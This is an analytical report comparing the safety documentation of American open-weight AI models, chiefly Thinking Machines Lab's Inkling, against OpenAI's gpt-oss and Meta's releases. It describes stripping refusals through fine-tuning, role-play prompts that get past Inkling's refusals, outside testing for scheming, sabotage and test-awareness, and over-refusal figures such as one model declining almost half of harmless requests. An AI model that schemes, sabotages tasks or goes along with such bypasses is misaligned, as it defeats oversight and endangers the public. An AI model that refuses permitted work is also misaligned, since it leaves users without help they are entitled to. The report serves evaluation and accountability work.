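# What American Open-Weight AI Startups Disclose About Safety Testing

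## What is safety documentation, and which startups are compared?

Safety documentation is the text an AI developer publishes to describe a model's risks, the tests it ran for them and the safeguards it added. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes new text. Its safety documentation can be a few paragraphs of cautions or a report of more than a hundred pages. Buyers, researchers and regulators depend on these documents because they cannot see a company's internal tests.

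Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Arcee AI, Deep Cogito and Nous Research are venture-backed American companies that let anyone download their models. Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling in July 2026. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the accompanying document was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. Whether his remark applies to the whole group depends on what each company published and in what kind of document.

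### Open weights

A language model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) notes that people often call the weights the model's brains. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can watch for misuse, close accounts, quickly add filters or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

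A fully open-source model provides access to its training code and data as well as its weights, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. By that definition, Reflection's model Beam has only open weights, because the company released tools for running and customizing it but not its complete pretraining data or training pipeline (Turing Post, 2026).

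Nobody can undo such a release. Inkling already has an independent mirror on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share model files, and a notice on the mirror's page disclaims any affiliation with Thinking Machines Lab. If the company deleted its own files, the mirror and every private download would remain. Inkling is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the files, and the licence's copyright grant is irrevocable. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

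The developer also cannot hold users to the purpose it intended. OpenAI meant gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models, for sorting content according to a written policy. It advises against using them as chatbots, but explains in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that it tested them as chatbots too because anyone with the weights can use them that way.

This makes the period before release especially important, because it is the only time a bad test result can stop a model's release. On October 5, 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Beam was still in final red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Reflection released the weights eleven days later.

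Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, has argued that openness improves safety because more people can inspect and stress-test a model, according to Turing Post. Outsiders can indeed run any test on downloaded weights without permission, but they can start only after release. Their findings can warn users and shape the next model, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the current one.

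### Four kinds of document

A model card is a short document, published with a model, that describes the model's design, intended uses, test scores and limits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is typical. It covers the licence, the hardware needed to run the model, the architecture and a large table of benchmark scores. Its safety section is four paragraphs long.

A technical report is a longer paper on how a developer built and trained a model. Engineers read it to learn which methods worked. It may not discuss safety.

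A system card is a long safety document in which a developer reports its risk tests for a model, the results and the safeguards, so that readers can judge whether the decision to release was sound. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, counted 122 pages in the card that Anthropic published for two of its Claude models in 2025, including 36 on tests for the most severe risks (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

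A frontier safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does if it finds them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the text of one into the public domain. It covers identifying risks, deciding which are acceptable, standards for evaluations, outside assessors, monitoring after release, and who in the company is responsible. A framework specifies in advance which test results would stop a release. Without one, readers of a system card can see the results but have to guess where the company would have set that threshold.

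Developers use names like "model card" and "technical report" loosely. The Future of Life Institute lists a 122-page Anthropic document as a "model card", xAI uses the same name for a document about its risk evaluations, and OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard is largely about safety. A comparison between companies therefore has to rely on the documents' contents rather than their titles.

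### Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

Safety sections often mix two kinds of test that measure very different things. One is the refusal benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that measures how often a model declines requests. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes a well-known example with 400 items on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, in which a second program judges whether each reply is safe. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests, while a widely used leaderboard version sends each request to the model directly, so their scores are not comparable.

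A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a test but be useless, so developers also measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest has 450 prompts for this purpose. Some are harmless but sound dangerous. According to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, each of these is paired with a similar prompt that is unsafe, so the test detects both excessive caution and excessive compliance.

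A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give real help with severe harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, not whether it is willing to. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) covers willingness and ability under separate headings, one for the potential for abuse and the other for "dual-use capabilities", meaning skills that can be used for good or harm. It gives the example that a terrorist group trying to make chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, regardless of the model's tone. Some of these evaluations are question sets. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, sometimes in a real laboratory.

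Refusals interfere with such tests because they don't show whether the model knows the answer. Testers therefore use a helpful-only variant, a copy of the model trained to comply with all requests. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling using similar models, which it calls "refusal-suppressed variants".

With open weights, anyone can take the same step. Models learn to refuse requests during training, and more training can remove this behavior, often with little loss of other abilities. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering a military version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by 2% on average. Guardrails can also change when a customer modifies a model for an innocent purpose. Reflection supplies tools that measure how customization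 changes Beam's capabilities and guardrails, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab advises customers not to rely on Inkling's refusals alone and suggests adding a moderation program that screens inputs and outputs. This is sound advice for a company that runs a public chatbot, but someone running the model to get harmful answers will leave the filter off. A refusal score therefore describes how the unmodified model responds to ordinary users. The capability test matters far more for the worst cases, because it measures what the model can still do after someone has removed its refusals.

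Developers of open models tend to judge capability test results by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that of models already available. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling gave no material help beyond what the open-weight ecosystem already offers. The reasoning is sensible, since an attacker gains nothing from a second model as good as one he already has. But readers can check the comparison only if the developer names the other models and gives the scores. If each developer measures its model against the latest release, the baseline can also drift upward with every model.

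### The five companies

The table lists both total and active parameters where both apply, because most of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). "Unconfirmed" means unconfirmed as of December 5, 2026.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Open model and size | Release and licence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
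| Thinking Machines Lab | By 2025 | $2 billion seed round | Inkling: 975 billion parameters, 41 billion active | July 15, 2026; Apache 2.0 | From scratch, with some data from other open models |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | About $2.1 billion, plus a reported $2.5 billion in 2026 | Beam: 501 billion, 23 billion active | October 16, 2026; Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
| Arcee AI | 2023 | Under $50 million before a 2026 round of reportedly at least $150 million | Trinity Large: 400 billion, 13 billion active | 2026, first as a preview; Apache 2.0 | From scratch |
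| Deep Cogito | 2024 | More than $56 million | Cogito v1 (first generation): 3 to 70 billion | 2025; free commercial use up to 700 million monthly users | Built on Meta's Llama |
| Nous Research | 2023 | $90 million in October 2026; earlier sums unconfirmed | Hermes 4; size unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The company began by fine-tuning Llama |

The "well-funded" startups here have raised widely different amounts. Reflection has raised nearly forty times as much as Deep Cogito, even without the 2026 round that Turing Post lists as reported. Thinking Machines Lab, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's company, raised its $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing anything, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that Deep Cogito, founded by two former Google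 employees, closed its largest round only in August 2026.

Arcee is a special case because it trained its main model, Trinity Large, before its latest funding round. VentureBeat reported that the company had 30 staff and just under $50 million in total capital when it trained the model. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) puts the cost of Arcee's entire 2025 line-up, including salaries, at about $20 million. The new round came in September 2026. Arcee did not disclose the amount, but a source told Fortune it was at least $150 million. It would be unfair to judge Trinity Large's documents by the standard of a company that already had that money.

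Two of the companies have made more than one release. Thinking Machines Lab followed Inkling with a smaller model of 276 billion parameters, which the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates to July 30, 2026. When Deep Cogito launched its first generation of models, it promised larger ones of up to 671 billion parameters, the news site TechRound reported at the time.

Nous Research uses the name "Hermes" for both its language models and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with whichever model the user picks. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) mentions an MIT licence, but that licence applies to the agent, and the models may have different terms.

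The last column of the table matters for safety. A company that trains a model from scratch is the first that could test it, so it has no earlier results to cite. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model starts with that model's knowledge, including the dangerous parts. It can cite the original developer's tests, but those were run before the fine-tuning, which may have weakened the model's refusals. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* describes Cogito v1 as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, which places Deep Cogito in the second group.

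### The American alternative

These startups market themselves largely as alternatives to Chinese labs, which lead the market for open models. Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, told VentureBeat that large organizations he spoke with could not use Chinese-based architectures, while Western companies had stopped releasing strong models of their own. Antonoglou told Turing Post that Reflection turned from coding agents to a general model because, after Meta's disappointing Llama 4, the West had no powerful open model to build on. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes Beam as a challenge to the Chinese models that many American firms already use because they cost less. In a post on *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the latest version of its model, Arcee calls permissive American open weights "necessary" for the country.

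The contrast between American and Chinese models is less clear than the marketing suggests. Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training, and Reflection's own figures put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 ahead of Beam. Customers who avoid Chinese models out of distrust still need to see an American model's test results, because they can learn little about its safety from where its developer is based.

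### Testing and disclosing

Running a safety test and publishing its result are separate tasks, and a company may do the first without the second. Sierra Ventures' *Member of Technical Staff* listing, an advert for a safety post at Reflection, covers both tasks. The person hired would work with outside evaluators on tests before release and help write the reports that explain decisions to the public. A company may also publish only part of what it found. Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling describes tests for biological and cyber risks and gives the company's conclusion, but no scores.

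A missing document therefore does not show that a company ran no tests. Below, "not found" means only that a search of the places named, up to the date given, turned up no such document. A company's statement that it tested a model is evidence that testing took place, but outsiders cannot tell from it how hard the test was or how close the model came to failing.

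## What do large American labs publish with open weights?

The fair comparison for the startups is what large labs publish about models they release for download. The longest safety reports cover closed models, and some of the safeguards they describe, such as monitoring users over time, work only while the company runs the model itself. OpenAI and Meta both released open weights in 2025 and 2026. Their safety disclosures at release ranged from a detailed set of test results to three paragraphs in an announcement.

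### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) is the safety document for both. Its content is closer to that of a system card, but OpenAI called it a model card because other people would build the systems in which the models run and decide how to keep those systems safe.

The tests follow OpenAI's standing policy, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks risks from biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a threshold called "High". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of extracts from such policies, includes the definition for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical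 threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise when other developers release stronger models.

Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Filters and account monitoring would not apply once the weights were released, so OpenAI needed to know whether gpt-oss stayed below High without them.

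OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b as released, and the model did not reach High in any of the three areas. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. This goes beyond testing a helpful-only variant, because adversarial fine-tuning can also make the model more skilled at the harmful task. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach High.

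This is strong evidence, because few attackers have better training tools than OpenAI. It is weaker for later years, since the weights remain available while training methods improve. OpenAI also limited the adversarial training to two of its three areas, leaving out self-improvement. Its summary of the card mentions tests only on the larger model. Testing only that model would be reasonable if the smaller one is less capable in every area.

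OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It compared the adversarially trained gpt-oss-120b with existing open models that had no such training, and on most of the tests at least one of them came close to matching it. The comparison is demanding for OpenAI because only its own model had the extra training. But gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead on the remaining tests, and OpenAI's summary doesn't identify the other models, give any scores, or name any reviewer from outside the company.

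### Meta's Code World Model

Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter open model from Meta for writing and reasoning about computer code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which is separate from the model's technical report, gives many more numbers than OpenAI's summary. Two of Meta's safety teams tested the model for cybersecurity risks and for chemical and biological risks, the areas that Meta's Frontier AI Framework treats as potentially catastrophic. They also ran a preliminary test of the model's tendency to misbehave.

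The teams ran the same tests on three existing open models: Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The cybersecurity results were as follows.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
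| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate steps completed on those machines, on average | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Meta's private exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the hacking tests, the model worked as an agent that could use a command line and a Python interpreter. It had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that real attackers can also try repeatedly. For the Hack The Box machines, which are practice targets from a training site, the testers told the model which kinds of vulnerability were present. When it failed a step, they gave it the answer so that it could try the next one. No model took over a machine, even with this help.

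The differences between the models are mostly small. Code World Model solved one fewer Cybench challenge than gpt-oss-120b, and the margins of error on their knowledge scores overlap. The results support Meta's claim that Code World Model is not clearly better at hacking than open models people could already download. They are also far from the two outcomes the framework is meant to prevent: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. But Meta acknowledges that its tests included no realistic corporate network and that better tools might bring out more ability.

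Meta tested the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology and their ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. It used public and private question sets, including two private sets of its own that stand in for the steps of making harmful agents. Code World Model performed as well as or worse than the other three models. The tests address two outcomes in Meta's framework: less skilled people obtaining medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled people obtaining high-impact biological ones. Meta did not design them to assess a third outcome in the framework, the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

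Meta rated Code World Model's overall risk "moderate" and gave this as its reason for releasing the weights. It also reported that the model showed undesirable tendencies about as often as most of the open models, while gpt-oss-120b showed them substantially less often.

The main gap is that Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is a weak assumption for open weights because one expert can retrain the model and share the result with people who lack that skill. The omission may also have affected the scores. In some hacking challenges, models described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out, and Meta thought safety training might be the cause. Meta wrote that it intended to include adversarial fine-tuning in future evaluations of open models.

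### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Its size makes it a closer match than Code World Model for the largest startup models, such as Inkling and Beam. Meta published the weights on October 15, 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes how to run the model on two desktop computers.

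The announcement's short safety section says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and found that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not identify the risk categories or the thresholds, and gives no safety scores. Meta referred readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether that report has appeared.

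Meta had committed to the release well before then. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported on August 10 that the company had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model. Meta also announced an independent board structure to govern model releases. The October announcement does not mention a decision by such a board.

A longer document with a similar name, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 28, 2026), describes the first, closed version of Muse Spark in more than 150 pages. The open model is version 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Version 1.1 has its own *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, but Meta kept control of that model's weights and offered it through its assistant and a paid interface for developers.

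In the April report, Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards likely reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring the long-term behavior of suspicious users. A person running downloaded weights could bypass all of these safeguards.

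The published refusal rates also depend on Meta's control, because Meta tested the deployed system rather than the model alone. That system refused 98.0% of requests in one biological test and 99.4% in a test on chemical agents. Outside testers who tried to get past the safeguards found a handful of working methods, and Meta blocked most of them in its assistant before launch.

Meta therefore needs to explain how a later version of a "high risk" model became safe enough to release without those controls. The additional safety training may be unusually hard to undo, or the framework's thresholds may have changed. Or Meta may have judged the release by marginal risk. In April it compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the main obstacles to making weapons. The strongest of them scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7), higher on biological threats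 (56.3 to 50.0), and the same on practical execution (92.0). These figures would support an argument that the release added little risk, but the October announcement does not make it.

The April safety report was also late. It is dated 20 days after Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the closed model on April 8. A delay in the full report on Muse Spark Open matters more, because Meta cannot withdraw that model.

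### Standing frameworks

All three releases refer to a standing company policy on severe risks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published such a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had since made the same promise. Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Arcee AI, Deep Cogito and Nous Research were not among the twelve. It is unconfirmed whether any of these five has published a policy since METR's count.

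Magic is a startup, which shows that a company does not need to be as large as Meta or Google to write such a policy. Magic's policy lists its main concerns as cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and maintain themselves, and possibly biological weapons. It commits the company to developing detailed tests for these dangers before it deploys frontier coding models, though promising to design tests takes much less work than running them. METR did not list Magic among the companies whose policies set conditions for halting a deployment.

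Even a large company's safety framework can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

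The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have not. But some of the weaknesses are directly relevant to decisions to release weights. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so readers of these policies cannot predict which test result would stop a release.

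Companies also change their policies, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company explains its changes. Meta, for example, used its Frontier AI Framework for Code World Model, then replaced it with a renamed successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. The announcement of Muse Spark Open refers to the policy by yet another name, and it is unconfirmed whether the thresholds changed too.

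### A checklist for open-weight releases

Eight items from these documents can serve as a standard for the startups. Readers can judge the evidence when a developer names the risk areas, gives numerical results and describes the test methods. Testing the model with its refusals removed, through a helpful-only variant or adversarial fine-tuning, matters especially for open weights. Naming outside testers shows that someone other than the developer examined the model. A release threshold and a standing framework show what the company had decided in advance. Publishing the results no later than the weights lets the first users see them before they build on the model.

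In the table, "unconfirmed" means the item may appear in a longer document, such as OpenAI's full card or Meta's card on Hugging Face, but this had not been verified as of December 5, 2026.

| Item | gpt-oss | Code World Model | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas named | Yes, three | Yes, two | Unconfirmed |
| Numerical results | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Test methods | In outline | Yes, in detail | Unconfirmed |
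| Testing with refusals removed | Yes, in two areas | No | Unconfirmed |
| Outside testers named | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Release threshold | Yes, below "High" | Yes, "moderate" | Meta reports meeting its thresholds but does not state them |
| Standing framework | Yes | Yes | Named, text unconfirmed |
| Published no later than the weights | Yes | Unconfirmed | Model card yes, full report no |

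Of the eight items, testing without refusals probably matters most for a highly capable open model. Code World Model lacks it, although its published results are the most detailed of the three. Such testing matters less for a small model that scores poorly on every dangerous-capability test, although refusals can themselves cause a poor score.

Some of the items also take more resources than others. Adversarial fine-tuning requires computing power and staff who know both the training methods and the dangerous subject. Much of Meta's work on Code World Model is easier to copy because the assessment was automated and several of its tests are public, including Cybench and the multiple-choice questions on cyber, biological and chemical knowledge. A startup that can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has the resources to run these tests and publish the scores.

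## What did Thinking Machines Lab disclose about Inkling?

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights on July 15, 2026, with a model card and a launch announcement. On July 31 it published a longer post explaining how it had tested the model and why it considered the release safe. Most public information about the testing comes from that post, so it was unavailable to anyone who downloaded Inkling in the first sixteen days.

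### The model card

The card's safety section covers three groups of risks. For everyday conversation, Thinking Machines Lab tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, and patterns that can harm vulnerable people, such as emotional dependence on the model or replies that support a user's delusions. Outside testers held long, open-ended conversations with Inkling, because some of these problems appear only after many exchanges.

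Thinking Machines Lab measured what Inkling knows about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how well it can guide someone through a procedure in these areas. The company also tested for loss of control, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, by measuring Inkling's ability to work as an agent, deceive strategically and sabotage tasks. It compared Inkling with leading public models and found it "materially below frontier capabilities".

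This list is broader than the two areas of catastrophic risk in Meta's report on Code World Model. But Thinking Machines gives each area only a sentence or two and names no dangerous-capability test in the section. The company writes that it "applied mitigations" before release but doesn't identify them. It also writes that its processing of training data "may include" filtering for safety, so it is unclear whether it removed any dangerous material from Inkling's data.

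Simon Willison's remark about the card's brevity is fair when compared with the long system cards of American labs, but the card's discussion of safety is at least as long as the one in Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open. Willison found Thinking Machines Lab's separate training data document even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it".

Sites that distribute the model add little safety information. Hugging Face's copy of the model card has the same safety text. NVIDIA, which also hosts Inkling, repeats the risk areas, marks the testing data as "Undisclosed" and refers readers to the original card.

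### Three refusal scores

The card's only safety scores are in its benchmark table. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial half of a test called FORTRESS, 95.9% on the benign half, and 98.6% on a test called StrongREJECT.

FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, notes that the knowledge needed to develop a chemical weapon is also useful for protection and education. The test therefore combines harmful requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar. For example, it might pair a disguised request for a nerve agent recipe with a question about how hospitals treat people exposed to nerve agents.

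Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, runs a public FORTRESS leaderboard that gives each model one score for its tendency to produce potentially harmful content and another for its tendency to refuse harmless requests. Lower scores are better on the leaderboard, but higher scores are better in Inkling's card, so readers can't compare the leaderboard and the card directly. Scale AI also uses some private prompts, in case models have seen the public ones during training. Thinking Machines Lab does not state in the card which prompts it used or how it graded the answers.

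StrongREJECT is a much easier test for current models. Thinking Machines Lab's launch post, *Inkling: Our Open-Weights Model*, describes it as a refusal test of "unambiguous harmful requests". The nine models in Inkling's card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, scored 98.6%, the same as Inkling, but only 36.0% on the adversarial half of FORTRESS. StrongREJECT can be used to identify a model with almost no safety training, but not to determine which of these models is hardest to trick.

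Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling has an "occasional tendency" to comply when a user sets up a role-play or asks for something harmful indirectly. The gap between Inkling's scores on the two tests is consistent with this weakness, since a test made up of blunt requests will mostly miss it.

The following figures come from the company's cards for Inkling and its smaller successor, Inkling-Small.

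| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
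| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 91.3% | 94.1% | 98.6% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score on harmful requests, 96.0%, but scored only 55.1% on the harmless ones, which means it failed to help with almost half of them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* offers a likely reason. Anthropic considered Fable 5's hacking abilities too dangerous to release without safeguards, so it added aggressive filters that also catch innocent requests.

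Other models better balanced refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored higher than Inkling on both halves of FORTRESS. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 13.3 points higher than Inkling on harmful requests and only 1.8 points lower on harmless ones. Both models are closed, and filters on the developers' servers may have contributed to their scores, but the results suggest that Inkling could refuse more harmful requests without becoming much less useful.

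Open-weight developers also have good reason to avoid excessive refusals, which inconvenience honest users but do little to stop attackers who can remove the refusal behavior.

In the launch post, the company claimed that Inkling had the "strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weights model we compared" on FORTRESS. Its lead over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was only 0.4 points on harmful requests, and the company gave no margin of error. Its 5.4-point lead on harmless requests is more convincing. The claim also depended on which models the company compared. The launch comparison did not include MiniMax M2.7, which scored 86.3% on harmful requests in the card for Inkling-Small, though it refused more harmless requests than Inkling did.

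### The Inkling-Small card

Thinking Machines Lab previewed Inkling-Small on July 15 but held back its weights until July 30 to finish testing it. That is good practice for a release that nobody can reverse. But the safety section of Inkling-Small's model card is identical to Inkling's except for the model's name.

Inkling and Inkling-Small differ in ways that matter for safety. According to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines trained the preview version of Inkling-Small for two more weeks on agentic coding tasks. The finished model surpassed Inkling in reasoning and agentic coding, but Inkling kept an advantage in factual knowledge, scoring 43.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with 20.6% for Inkling-Small.

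Better agentic coding could make Inkling-Small more useful than Inkling for cyberattacks, while weaker factual knowledge could make it less useful for biology. Both risks could still be below the level of existing open models, as the company concluded, but readers cannot tell from the repeated text whether either risk changed. The only safety difference they can see is in the refusal score, which fell by 6.4 points on the adversarial half of FORTRESS.

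### The post of July 31

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* covers both models and describes internal evaluations, external red-teaming and a fine-tuning study.

The internal evaluations had three parts. The first tested CBRN and hacking capabilities, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. The second tested a broad range of misuse, from direct requests for harmful content to harmful behavior while using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, as FORTRESS does, but in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The third part is especially relevant to Inkling, which accepts all three kinds of input, because a model that refuses a written request might still answer it when a user speaks it or shows it in a picture.

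The company reports that the results in every part were "in line with other open-weight models". This phrase is hard to interpret without numbers. On the adversarial half of FORTRESS, the open models in Inkling's card score from 36.0% to 78.0%, so a result could be in line with them and still be poor.

Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release, each in a different area.

| Organization | Area tested |
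|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's own specification of how the model should behave |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | CBRN and hacking capabilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognizes that it is in a test |

The listed areas cover both everyday harm and the most severe risks. FAR.AI and Apollo Research specialize in AI safety research. The company had mentioned external testers in its July card and launch post but had not named them.

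Thinking Machines summarizes all four sets of results in one sentence. It says testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant," did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company does not specify which testers reached which finding. The comparison is also a weak test in Handshake AI's area, because if existing open models respond badly to suicidal users, a new model could respond just as badly and still pass.

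For the fine-tuning study, the company ran helpful-only variants of both models through its CBRN and hacking tests. The variants gave no new help with dangerous tasks and were comparable to existing open models. The company also found that removing the refusals revealed little extra capability, so they were probably not hiding much dangerous skill.

The post calls this "adversarial fine-tuning" and credits OpenAI for the framework. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous tasks, but the post describes training the models only to comply. The study therefore does not show what capabilities a well-equipped attacker could get by also training Inkling on biology papers or hacking exercises. The company may have done more than it describes, since it says the aim was to find worst-case capabilities.

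### What is missing

The largest gap is in the dangerous-capability results. The company has published no score for Inkling or Inkling-Small on any CBRN, hacking or loss-of-control test in either card or in the July 31 post. It has not disclosed the names of the tests, the open models it used for comparison or the number of tasks. It also has not said how much computing went into the fine-tuning study or how much help the models received from tools.

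The numbers Thinking Machines Lab published measure refusals, the protection it trusts least. In its July 31 post, the company explains that refusals are not a "durable safeguard" for open weights. Its fine-tuning study addresses this problem, but the company described the results only in words, without scores. Meta, by contrast, published Code World Model's scores alongside those of three named open models. Scores are usually safe to publish, even though exact test questions about weapons can be dangerous to release.

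The post also does not report how long the outside testers had, whether they could examine or retrain the weights or only send prompts, or whether all four tested Inkling-Small as well as Inkling. Nor does it identify which version of the model they received, which matters because the company was still changing Inkling shortly before release. In the launch post, the company disclosed that its forecasting results, collected between June 30 and July 13, came from a different version than the released one, but it gave no such information about the safety tests.

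Reports by the testers could fill some of these gaps. As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI or Apollo Research has published one about Inkling.

Thinking Machines Lab has not said what result would have stopped Inkling's release. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add "material" risk but did not define how much risk is material. In the July 31 post, it calls its approach "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and promises a more detailed one that covers evaluations and conditions for access and for stopping.

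### The marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines Lab's case for releasing Inkling rests on marginal risk. The idea can be written as a subtraction. Let H(S) be the harm that attackers could do with S, the set of models they can already download. The marginal risk of a new model m is then

H(S together with m) − H(S).

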